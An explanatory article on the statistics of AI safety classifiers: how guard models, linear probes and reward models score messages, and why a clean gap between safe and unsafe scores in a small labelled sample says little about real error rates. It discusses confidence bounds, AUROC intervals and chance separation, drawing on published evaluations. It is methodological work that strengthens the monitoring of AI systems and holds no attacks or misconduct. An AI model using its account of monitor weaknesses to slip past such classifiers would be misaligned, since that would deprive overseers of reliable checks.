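# Gaps between safe and unsafe classifier scores, and how to set a threshold that holds on new data

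## What is a gap between safe and unsafe scores?

A safety classifier is a program that takes a message to or from an AI system and returns a numerical score for how likely the message is to be unsafe. Companies run these classifiers on chatbot traffic to block dangerous requests or to select logged conversations for human review. The classifier flags every message that scores above a chosen threshold and passes the rest.

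A common way to choose a threshold is to run the classifier on items that people have labelled safe or unsafe and compare the two groups' scores. In a small collection, every safe item often scores below every unsafe one. The gap, or separation band, is the range between the highest safe score and the lowest unsafe score. Any threshold inside it sorts the collection perfectly, but may not sort new items as well.

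### Where the scores come from

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to judge messages. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text up to about a word long, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a model to begin its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so the probability of that first token can serve as the score. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, use the log-odds, the logarithm of p(UNSAFE)/p(SAFE), which is above zero exactly when UNSAFE is more likely than SAFE. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, use a model whose final layers output 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, instead of a verdict. The largest number is the item's score.

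A linear probe is a much smaller classifier that uses a language model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Its score is z = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and constant b are learned from labelled examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this formula and counts a token as harmful when z is above 0. Because the probe scores each token separately, a message has many scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes averaging across consecutive tokens so that one unusual activation can't flag a whole message.

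Developers build reward models to predict which of several answers to a question a human would prefer. But a reward model gives any answer a score, and some researchers treat a low score as a sign of harm. A higher reward score means a better answer, so multiplying the scores by −1 makes them follow the usual convention, in which a higher score means more unsafe.

### Two kinds of error

A threshold t can go wrong in two directions. With n safe items and m unsafe items in a sample:

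false-positive rate = (safe items scoring above t) / n

miss rate = (unsafe items scoring t or less) / m

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, calls the same two quantities the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. A threshold's operating point is the pair of false-positive rate and detection rate it produces.

A classifier might score six safe items at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.31, and six unsafe items at 0.58, 0.74, 0.83, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99. The gap runs from the highest safe score, 0.31, to the lowest unsafe score, 0.58.

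| Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6/6 | 0/6 | 6/6 |
| 0.10 | 3/6 | 0/6 | 6/6 |
| 0.31 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 6/6 |
| 0.50 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 6/6 |
| 0.80 | 0/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| 0.95 | 0/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. For the twelve items, it starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for the classifier to flag anything. As the threshold falls through the unsafe scores, the curve climbs straight up the left edge to full detection. It starts moving right, along the top, only when the threshold drops below 0.31.

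The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one. In a sample, it is the fraction of the n × m unsafe-safe pairs in which the unsafe item scores higher, with each tie counting as half. Here the unsafe item scores higher in all 36 pairs, so the AUROC is 36/36 = 1.

The AUROC measures only ranking, so a classifier can have a good AUROC and a useless threshold. In an example from Barrios and Barrios, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains and attaches a picture taken either from above a rail yard or from the track itself. The small model Qwen3.5-2B puts the probability of UNSAFE at 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It ranks the two scenes correctly, with a gap between their scores, but the default threshold of 50% is above both scores, so the model labels both scenes safe. *A Safe Prototype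 Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a detector with some ranking ability accepted at most 9.5% of the safe responses in one dataset when held to a 5% target for unsafe responses let through.

### The sample and the population

Each of these rates has a sample version and a population version. The sample rate is the fraction of the safe (or unsafe) items at hand that fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and anyone can compute it exactly. The population rate is the one that matters, but it stays unknown. It is the probability that the next safe (or unsafe) item the classifier scores in use will fall on the wrong side.

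In the table, a threshold of 0.50 has a sample false-positive rate of 0/6. The population rate could be one in a thousand or one in ten. Even at one in ten, a random sample of six safe items would have no false positives about half the time.

It's easy to mistake a gap between two samples for a gap between the populations they came from. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tested an auditing tool by scoring ordinary language models and copies with their refusal behaviour removed, ten runs of each at three model sizes. (Their scores run the other way, with higher meaning safer.) At two sizes the groups didn't overlap and the AUROC was 1.00. They describe "the two populations" as fully disjoint, though they had shown this only for two sets of ten runs. At the third size one safe run scored low enough to fall in the unsafe range, and the AUROC fell to 0.98,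 meaning the safe run scored higher in 98 of the 100 safe-unsafe pairs.

The uncertainty interval that Gautam and colleagues give for the perfect cases is also uninformative. They used the bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from the existing runs. If the safe and unsafe scores from twenty runs don't overlap, they won't overlap in any sample drawn from those runs, so the interval was bound to be 1.000 to 1.000.

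In larger tests, safe and unsafe scores tend to overlap clearly. Ovalle and colleagues scored 7,533 labelled requests and responses with their own classifier and seven other models. With its threshold set to flag no more than 10% of the 1,716 safe requests, their classifier missed 169 of the 1,479 harmful ones. None of the other models caught every harmful request at that limit either. When scores overlap like this, there is no gap, and choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to accept. Allowing the classifier to flag 10% of safe requests instead of 5% raised its detection rate from 78.6% to 88.6%. The developers describe its default threshold of 0.5 as only a starting point and advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

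### One fact under three names

A sample has a gap exactly when its AUROC is 1, or equivalently, when some threshold makes no errors on it.

If there is a gap, the highest safe score is below the lowest unsafe score. All n × m pairs of a safe and an unsafe score are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the AUROC is 1, every pair is in the right order, including the highest safe score and the lowest unsafe score, so a threshold equal to the highest safe score flags every unsafe item and no safe one. If some threshold t makes no errors, every safe score is at most t and every unsafe score is above t, so there is a gap between the highest safe score and the lowest unsafe score.

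So if a developer reports a gap, a perfect AUROC and an error-free threshold picked on the same items, all three are the same finding.

A few new items can close the gap. Suppose a seventh safe item scores 0.44. The gap now runs from 0.44 to 0.58, about half its former width, and the AUROC is still 1. Then an eighth safe item scores 0.63, above the lowest unsafe score, which closes the gap. The AUROC falls only to 0.979, because 47 of the 48 pairs are still in the right order, but every threshold now makes at least one error. A threshold of 0.50 flags the safe item at 0.63, a threshold of 0.65 misses the unsafe item at 0.58, and a threshold of 0.60 makes both errors. The population hasn't changed, and the larger sample represents it slightly better.

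Statisticians call this situation complete separation. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, describe it as the case in which a variable, or a weighted sum of variables, splits the two outcome groups and so predicts every observation perfectly. If the prediction is perfect for only some observations, they call the separation quasi-complete. For example, separation is quasi-complete when the highest safe score ties with the lowest unsafe score and all other scores are in order. Statisticians mostly treat separation as a nuisance because the standard fit of a logistic regression then has no finite solution. *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod*, a paper on clinical trials, notes that separation is more likely in smaller samples.

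Even a large dataset can have separation if every case in one group has the same outcome, however many cases the other groups contain. One example from Šinkovec and colleagues is a study of four bowel purgatives with 4,132 patients in its preliminary data. Every procedure in the smallest treatment group had succeeded, which is quasi-complete separation. The final data had 5,000 patients and included one failure in that group, which removed the separation.

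In learning theory, the gap is an example of a version space, which *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) defines as the set of all hypotheses consistent with the labels currently known. Here, each hypothesis is a threshold t on the score. For the twelve items, the version space is every t from 0.31 up to, but not including, 0.58.

On this view, a new item matters only if it rules out some of the consistent thresholds. Another unsafe item at 0.90 would rule out none. The safe item at 0.44 removed every threshold below 0.44, and the one at 0.63 emptied the set. Gonen and colleagues work mainly in the realizable setting, which assumes that some candidate rule gets every label right, so the set of consistent rules can shrink but never become empty. That assumption may not hold for a safety classifier.

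### A published threshold in a gap

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original and three that Pant trained further to be safer and more helpful. Pant scored their answers with a reward model, OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*. The scores ranged from about −10 for the worst answers to +3 for the best. Higher scores are safer here, so an answer counted as harmful if it scored below the cut-off.

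Pant put the cut-off at −3. The reason was a gap: harmful responses "consistently scored below -4", while benign or neutral ones hovered around −2 to +1. So −3 is the midpoint of an apparently empty band from −4 to −2. (With the signs reversed, harmful answers lie above 4, benign ones between −1 and 2, and the threshold is 3.)

Pant doesn't say how many answers those ranges are based on, or how many of them were harmful, and mentions only manual inspection of "a wide range of samples". The evaluation that followed tested each of the four models on the same 100 prompts, of which 50 contained the words *kill*, *murder* or *rape* and 50 were ordinary requests for help.

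The results of that evaluation cast doubt on the gap. The percentages Pant reports imply that 105 of the 200 answers to ordinary requests scored −2 or lower, outside the range given for benign answers. The original model's answers to these requests averaged −2.89, inside the band that was supposed to be empty. A likely reason, Pant suggests, is that many of the original model's answers were irrelevant, incomplete or blank, and the reward model gives such answers very low scores. A cut-off on this score therefore can't separate harmful answers from merely useless ones, such as blanks. On the violent prompts, all four averages fell between −3.52 and −3.68, also inside the band, but this is weaker evidence because a mixture of very low and fairly high scores could produce the same averages.

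The reward model also wasn't an obvious source of clean gaps. OpenAssistant trained it to rank answers to the same question, not to score answers to different questions on one scale. It picked the preferred answer 69.25% of the time on validation data from Anthropic's collection of human preferences, which also supplied Pant's prompts. Some of those pairs are close calls, as Pant notes, so the figure probably understates how well the model would spot a flagrantly harmful answer. But Pant uses the −3 cut-off as the definition of harm and never measures its error rate against separate labels. A misplaced threshold would therefore change the main results, in which between 36% and 48% of answers to the violent prompts count as harmless, without showing up as an error.

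### Two open questions

Separation can exist in the whole population or only in the sample, and Šinkovec and colleagues allow for both. It can be a feature of the process that generates the data, in which case it will persist however many items are added, or an artefact of sampling that more items will remove. We can't tell which from the twelve scores alone, because they would look the same in both cases.

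Every threshold inside the gap classifies the sample perfectly, so sample errors can't be used to choose among them. In their tests, Ovalle and colleagues used the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items. With only six safe items, that means flagging none, so their rule gives the bottom edge of the gap, 0.31. Pant usually takes the midpoint, which would give 0.445. A developer who especially wants to avoid false alarms might choose 0.57. A new safe item scoring 0.44 would be flagged at the 0.31 threshold but not at the other two, and a new unsafe item scoring 0.50 would be missed only at 0.57.

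## What do zero errors on a small sample show?

A sample with no errors is evidence against high error rates but not against low ones, and a larger sample gives evidence against lower rates. The arithmetic is simplest for a threshold fixed before anyone has seen the scores. The same limits hold for any threshold picked from inside a gap between safe and unsafe scores, though the reason is less obvious.

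### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose a developer settles on a threshold of 0.50 and only then scores n safe items. If the true false-positive rate is p and the items are independent random draws from the population, the probability of zero false positives is (1 − p)^n. With six items, that probability is 1.6% if the true rate is 50%, so zero errors is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate is 5%, the probability is 74%, so zero errors is hardly evidence against it.

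The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. For a sample of size n, the bound is approximately 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small error rate p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

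| Safe items, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If the classifier makes no errors on six safe messages, the developer still can't rule out that it flags more than a third of all safe messages. Pant doesn't report how many answers the gap is based on, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

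*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to tests designed to provoke harmful answers from a model. No harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 313 prompts of another set, StrongREJECT, 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, compared with 299 for a model that fails on one in a hundred.

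Kaur argues partly against people who dismiss such tests altogether, and the numbers give some support to both sides. A clean result on 520 prompts is about fourteen times as likely if the true error rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. With 20 items, even the ratio for 0.5% against 1% is only 1.1, so a clean result barely helps distinguish those two rates.

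### How to read the bound

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% upper bound, which is a cautious limit rather than a best guess, can cause problems when used in later calculations. If a developer tests 20 safe messages and sees no false alarms, the bound gives 139 false alarms per 1,000 safe messages. A Bayesian who started out treating every rate as equally plausible would expect 45, and one who started from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to express ignorance, would expect 24. Since these priors disagree, the paper recommends one that uses what is already known, which for a classifier might include results on similar traffic. In *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, however, Flater (2019) finds that Bayesian and conventional methods both estimate a test's predictive value poorly when a sample has very few or very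 many positive results, and he knows of no neat solution.

Software may also report a higher upper limit than the table does. For 0 out of 20, many programs give an interval from 0 to 16.8%, not 13.9%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for the statistics program Prism, explains why. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. With zero events, the lower limit is 0 and the true rate can't be below it, so the upper limit carries 97.5% confidence.

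Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, consider the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which yields the bound above, too wide. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is approximate, or a Bayesian interval, either of which would give a smaller bound. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. However, they averaged over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a safety threshold needs a limit that holds for the particular classifier being tested. The one-sided Wilson bound for 0 errors out of 20 is 11.9%. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 12% would produce no errors in 7.8% of such samples, so the Wilson bound would be too low for that classifier more often than the intended 5% of the time. The exact bound is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate.

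These bounds assume that the test items are independent. Kaur points out that they often aren't, because test writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. For this situation Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets the flagging rate vary between templates. With 100 safe prompts, ten from each of ten templates, and a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of prompts that share a template, the bound under this model rises from 3.0% to about 4.2%. If prompts from the same template always passed or failed together, the 100 prompts would provide only as much information as ten independent ones, and the bound would be 26%.

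Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which counts four of 328 prompts as failures, with five answers sampled per prompt. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But users receive single answers, and the published count isn't enough to calculate the failure rate per answer.

### A threshold chosen from the gap

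Developers often score the items first, see a gap and put the threshold inside it. This doesn't change the bound, even though choosing and testing a threshold on the same items normally makes results look better than they are.

Raising a threshold never increases the share of safe items it flags. Within the gap, the true rate of false positives is therefore highest at the bottom edge, which is the highest safe score in the sample. An upper bound on the rate there also holds for every other threshold in the gap.

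Let t* be the lowest threshold with a true false-positive rate of p or less. A threshold set at the highest safe score can have a true rate above p only if that score is below t*, which means all n safe items scored below t*. Each safe item scores below t* with probability at most 1 − p, so all n do with probability at most (1 − p)^n.

This is the same expression as before, so the table still applies. In the twelve-item example, the thresholds 0.31, 0.445 and 0.57 all have a false-positive rate of at most 39%, with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. It also doesn't depend on how the developer chose a threshold in the gap, because it can fail for any of those thresholds only if the highest safe score in the sample is unusually low.

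The typical rate is much lower than the bound. If ties are impossible, a new safe item is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 safe scores, so it beats the previous highest with probability 1/(n + 1). Averaged over many samples of 20, the false-positive rate at the highest safe score is therefore 4.8%, about a third of the 13.9% bound. (Thresholds set at the second or third highest safe score follow a similar rule, with different numbers.)

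The argument holds only if the developer chose the classifier before testing it on the 20 safe items. A developer who tries ten probes on those items and keeps one that shows a gap has had ten chances to get a misleading result by luck. Allowing each probe a 0.5% chance of such a result, instead of 5%, restores the guarantee but raises the bound from 13.9% to 23.3%.

### Both error rates at once

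The miss rate can be bounded the same way, with the order reversed. Every threshold in the gap is below the lowest unsafe score, so its miss rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/m), again with 95% confidence. With m = 20 unsafe items, the bound is 13.9%.

But a developer usually wants both limits to hold at the same time. If each can fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails can be almost 10%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in each formula keeps that chance to at most 5%. For 20 safe and 20 unsafe items, the upper bounds on the false-positive rate and the miss rate are then both 16.8%. For the six safe and six unsafe items in the earlier example, they are both 46%.

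*Distribution-free confidence bounds for ROC curves* (1991) gives a more general result of this kind for diagnostic tests whose users choose a cut-off by looking at the ROC curve. Its bounds form a rectangle that contains the test's true operating point with a stated confidence. The split bounds also form a rectangle. For a gap with 20 items on each side, it covers false-positive rates from 0 to 16.8% and detection rates from 83.2% to 100%.

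The 5% chance of error needn't be split evenly between the two bounds. With 1,000 safe items and 20 unsafe ones, an even split bounds the false-alarm rate at 0.4% and the miss rate at 16.8%. Allotting 0.5% to the safe side and 4.5% to the unsafe side gives bounds of 0.5% and 14.4%, which is probably a better trade-off. Getting the miss-rate bound below 13.9% requires more unsafe items, whatever the split and however many safe items the developer adds.

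### When people report only the gaps

The guarantee applies to all samples of a given size, including those in which the scores overlap and leave no gap. The chance that a sample has a gap and the bound fails is at most 5%, but among only the samples that have a gap, the bound can fail much more often.

A classifier might score 15% of safe items above every unsafe item and the other 85% below every unsafe item. A test with 20 safe items would show a gap only if it included none of that 15%, which has a probability of 0.85^20, or 3.9%. If 1,000 teams each ran such a test, about 39 would find a gap. Each of them could correctly calculate a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the share of safe items flagged, but all 39 bounds would be false, because every threshold in their gaps flags at least 15% of safe items. The 95% guarantee would still hold, because it allows up to 5% of teams to get a false bound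 and only about 3.9% did. But if the other 961 teams published nothing, every published bound would be false.

In general, the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds p, given that a gap appeared, can be as high as

(1 − p)^n / (probability of a gap)

and of course no higher than 1. If a gap appears in 80% of samples, a 5% risk becomes at most 6.25%. If gaps are rare, the bound may be worthless. The developer doesn't know how likely a gap was, which depends on how far the two populations overlap and on the sample sizes.

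A developer can choose a rule that doesn't depend on finding a gap, such as setting the threshold at the highest safe score regardless of how the unsafe items score. If the developer commits to this rule beforehand and reports the result either way, the false-positive bound holds at its full 95% confidence. If any unsafe items score below the threshold, the developer counts them as misses and reports a miss rate above zero.

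Gautam and colleagues' results, published in May 2026, are a good example of full reporting. Their table lists 12 combinations of judge model, auditor model and target size. Five separated the two groups perfectly and the other seven had AUROCs down to 0.890, so a gap was common but far from certain. (The 12 results aren't independent, since different judges graded the same transcripts.) One of the perfect combinations had ten runs per group. For a threshold in its gap, the upper bound on each error rate is 31%, if both bounds are to hold together. These bounds apply to future runs of the same models on the same scenarios.

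### Why the usual error bars vanish

The standard formulas do not capture this uncertainty. The usual standard error of a proportion r is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is 0 or 1. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the confidence interval then shrinks to a single point, as if the result were certain. Bootstrapping the error rate gives the same result, because resampling from a sample with no errors never produces one.

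The same thing happens to the bootstrap interval for a perfect AUROC. Gautam and colleagues list five combinations with a perfect AUROC, and all five have an interval of [1.000, 1.000], each from 1,000 resamples. Two other combinations have an AUROC of 0.995, which with 100 pairs means that one pair tied and the other 99 were in the right order. That single tie hardly changes the evidence, but it widened their intervals to [0.970, 1.000].

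DeLong's method, the main alternative to the bootstrap, doesn't help. It estimates uncertainty from how much items in the same group differ in the share of the other group they outrank. In a separated sample, every unsafe item outranks every safe one, so there are no differences to measure. pROC, a package for ROC analysis in the programming language R, prints a warning when the AUROC is 1. Its documentation page *Compute the confidence interval of a ROC curve* explains that both methods return no interval in that case, which is misleading because "the variance is of course not null".

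The percentile bootstrap, which Gautam and colleagues used, can still be a good method in general. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of interval methods, found it the most robust across settings. A shortage of distinct resamples doesn't fully explain the zero-width intervals either. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores where few borrowers default, notes that a group of six scores has at most 462 distinct resamples, and that intervals for the AUROC become less reliable for groups of six or fewer. A group of ten has 92,378, but the intervals for the perfect combinations still had no width.

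### Lower bounds for a perfect AUROC

A useful interval for a perfect AUROC needs a lower end below 1. *Confidence Bounds When the Estimated ROC Area Is 1.0* (Obuchowski and Lieber, 2002) offers bounds to replace the zero-width interval. As with a zero error rate, the general approach is to find the lowest true AUROC at which a perfect sample would still occur 5% of the time.

It's easy to misjudge what zero errors show by counting the wrong thing. In *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, a thread on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, Anderson (2009) asked about an AUROC of 1 for which Stata had printed an interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006. A StataCorp employee confirmed that this was a bug and suggested working around it by treating the AUROC as a proportion with one success per observation. For another of Anderson's datasets, with 47 observations, 15 of them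 positive, that gave a lower bound of 0.925 with 97.5% confidence.

That bound is too high. Suppose each positive case scores above all the negative ones with probability 0.925 and below all of them otherwise. The true AUROC is then 0.925, and a sample with 15 positives will show perfect separation with probability 0.925^15, or 31%. With a valid bound, this probability would be below 2.5%.

When a sample is separated perfectly, the lower bound on the true AUROC depends on the size of the smaller group. If we match each of the 15 positives with a different negative at random, the 15 pairs are independent, and each is in the right order with probability A, the true AUROC. A perfect sample needs all 15 pairs to be in the right order, so its probability is at most A^15. The 97.5% lower bound on A is therefore 0.025^(1/15), or 0.78. By the same argument, ten runs per group, as in Gautam and colleagues'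 tests, give a 95% lower bound of 0.74.

With very few items, this bound may not exclude chance. *Foot pressure dynamics during Taijiquan standing meditation* reports an AUROC of 1.0 for telling beginners from other practitioners, in 21 training subjects and again in nine validation subjects. Its authors call such estimates "likely optimistic". Nine people can form at most four non-overlapping pairs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

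Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. In the Stata thread, Feiveson (2009) described handling the same problem by fitting a model to the data, simulating new samples and measuring how much the AUROC varied. The result depends on the model. If safe and unsafe scores both follow bell curves of equal width, the 95% lower bound for ten items per group is about 0.90, compared with 0.74 from the pairing argument. The bounds differ because items that score far out of place are very unlikely under the bell curves but possible under the pairing argument. Ten items per group are too few to check whether such items are really that rare.

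## How easily does a gap appear by chance, and how fast does it close?

The gap in a collection is U − L, where L is the highest safe score and U is the lowest unsafe score. Changes to the other scores don't affect the gap unless a safe score rises above L or an unsafe score falls below U. A new item narrows the gap if it is safe and scores above L, or if it is unsafe and scores below U. Any other new item leaves the gap unchanged, so the gap can only shrink or stay the same as the collection grows.

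The gap shrinks in occasional jumps as items are added. If the scores are independent and never tie, the k-th safe item sets a new high with probability 1/k, so the highest safe score changes only about four times on average between the 21st and the 1,000th safe item. If both groups double in size, the highest safe score stays the same with probability 1/2, as does the lowest unsafe score. Both stay the same with probability 1/4, however good the classifier is. A developer who collects twice as many items and sees exactly the same gap may have been lucky.

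The bootstrap can't show how the gap will shrink, because it only redraws existing items. With 20 items per group, 59% of bootstrap samples leave out at least one of the two items that bound the gap and so have a wider gap, and none have a narrower one. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) proves that the bootstrap also fails to estimate the distribution of a larger sample's highest value whenever the original sample lacks the population's maximum, as it always does for continuous scores.

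### The probability of a gap

For independent, continuous scores, the probability that n safe and m unsafe items show a gap is

P(gap) = ∫ n f(s) F(s)^(n−1) [1 − G(s)]^m ds

Here s is a possible value of the highest safe score, and the integral adds up the probability of a gap over all such values. The density of safe scores, f(s), measures how likely a given safe item is to score close to s. The factor n is there because any of the n safe items could be the highest. F(s) is the probability that a safe item scores at most s, so F(s)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 safe items all score at most s. G(s) is the same probability for an unsafe item, so [1 − G(s)]^m is the probability that all m unsafe items score above s.

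*Exact Probability Distribution for the ROC Area under Curve* (Ekström, Åkerrén Ögren and Sjöblom, 2023) derives an equivalent formula by starting from the lowest score among the positive cases instead of the highest among the negative ones.

### A gap from a useless classifier

If a classifier can't distinguish safe from unsafe items at all, F and G are the same and the integral simplifies to

P(gap) = n! m! / (n + m)!

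If a classifier is useless, every arrangement of the safe and unsafe labels in a ranking by score is equally likely, and only one arrangement puts all the safe items below all the unsafe ones. Five safe and five unsafe items have 252 possible arrangements, so the probability of a gap is 1/252. It falls to 1/924 for six of each, as in the twelve-item example, and to 1/184,756 for ten of each.

*Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) applies the same reasoning to an economics experiment with seven trading sessions. In three sessions the traders had more cash, and the average share price in each of those three was higher than in any of the other four. If the extra cash had no effect, the probability of this result would be 1/35, or about 2.9%, which is the lowest probability this test can give with seven sessions.

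A classifier can show that it beats guessing with much less than a full gap. *Sidák-type tests for the two-sample problem based on precedence and exceedance statistics* (Stoimenova and Balakrishnan, 2016) studies tests that, in our terms, count the unsafe items above the highest safe score plus the safe items below the lowest unsafe score. With ten items per group, a full gap gives a count of 20, but a count of 6 is enough for significance at the 5% level, because a useless classifier reaches 6 or more only 4.3% of the time. In Gautam and colleagues' tests of an auditing tool, with ten runs per group, one overlapping run removed the gap and lowered the AUROC to 0.98. By Ekström and colleagues' method, a useless tool would reach 0.98 or more with probability 4/184,756, or about 1 in 46,000, so the result was still very strong evidence that the tool was detecting something.

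Evidence about error rates is much harder to get. Suppose safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width and the true AUROC is 0.95. Even at its best threshold, the classifier would flag 12% of safe items and miss 12% of unsafe ones. With five items per group, it would still show a gap about half the time. That is about 130 times as often as a useless classifier would, so a gap is good evidence of some ability to tell safe items from unsafe ones. But a classifier that never made an error would show a gap every time, which is only about twice as often, so a gap barely helps to distinguish a 12% error rate from zero.

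### Searching for a gap

The probability of 1 in 252 applies to one classifier chosen in advance. If a developer tries 175 useless classifiers with independent scores on the same ten items, there is about an even chance that at least one shows a gap.

Searches inside language models can be much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, or 131,072 numbers in all. Suppose a researcher checks each of these for a gap in either direction, using five safe and five unsafe messages. Even if none of the numbers were related to safety, about 1,040 of them would separate the two groups on average. With ten messages per group, the average would be about 1.4.

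Ekström and colleagues faced this problem when they compared 53,352 candidate cancer tests, built from 39 blood proteins, with an existing test that had an AUROC of 0.88. To allow for the number of candidates, they required a higher AUROC before counting a candidate as better. A candidate had to exceed 0.978 for oesophageal cancer, which had only 45 patients, and 0.919 for all cancers together, which had 1,004.

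Fitting a classifier to the items is an even less constrained search. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights. When a probe has far more weights than training items, some choice of weights will separate almost any set of labels, including random ones. A gap on the training items is then no evidence that the probe can tell safe from unsafe on new items.

Models with fewer weights can also separate random outcomes if the sample is small. *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod* reports 10,000 simulations of a clinical trial in which the treatment had no effect. The outcomes were completely separated in 18.02% of simulated trials with 49 patients, 3.36% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. The percentages depend on that trial's design and model, so they don't carry over to a safety classifier, but they show how quickly chance separation can disappear as a sample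 grows.

### Two bell curves

Suppose safe scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe scores follow one with mean 5 and the same standard deviation. These scores can be any number, like log-odds, rather than probabilities between 0 and 1. This classifier is excellent, with an AUROC of 0.9998, and a threshold of 2.5 would misclassify only 0.62% of each group.

The average highest score among n safe items is

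E(n) = ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard bell curve. This is a special case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The integral has no simple solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values up to n = 200. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4. By symmetry, the average lowest score among n unsafe items is 5 − E(n), so the average gap is 5 − 2E(n).

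| Items per group | Average highest safe score | Average gap | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 98% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.3 | 95% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.5 | 0.002% |

A negative gap means that the two groups' scores overlap. Almost every developer who tested this classifier with 20 items per group would find a gap, but only about one in 50,000 would with 1,000 per group.

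The gap also varies a lot between samples of the same size. With 20 items per group, its standard deviation is about 0.74, so two developers testing the same classifier could easily find gaps of 0.5 and 2.0. Collecting more items of only one kind can remove the gap. With 1,000 safe items and only 20 unsafe ones, the average gap is −0.1.

Suppose a developer with 20 items per group gets the average result, a gap from 1.87 to 3.13. Both ends look perfect as thresholds, but their true error rates are very different. A threshold of 1.87 flags 3.1% of safe items, while 3.13 flags only 0.09%. On 100,000 safe messages, that is about 3,100 false alarms or about 90. The miss rates are the other way round, 0.09% at the lower threshold and 3.1% at the higher one. (The average false-positive rate at the highest safe score is still 4.8%, because some samples have an unusually low highest score.)

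A better classifier keeps its gap in larger samples. If the two means are 4 standard deviations apart, the average gap reaches zero at about 27 items per group. At 5 standard deviations it takes about 98 items per group, at 6 about 450 and at 8 about 18,000. At roughly these sample sizes, even the best threshold would make about one error in total. A gap therefore tends to last until the sample is large enough for errors to be likely, so a gap in a smaller sample is weak evidence about the error rate.

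If the two groups' standard deviations differ, the group with the more variable scores tends to produce more extreme items, so it may do more to close the gap. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, the score from a single run of a safe model typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The models with their refusal behaviour removed needed fewer runs to give a stable average. This difference may explain why the one run that prevented a perfect separation was from a safe model.

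### Are real extremes like those of a bell curve?

Bell curves have thin tails, so going from 100 items to 1,000 raises the average highest score by only 0.73 standard deviations. Real scores may have fatter tails, which would make the gap close faster than in the table.

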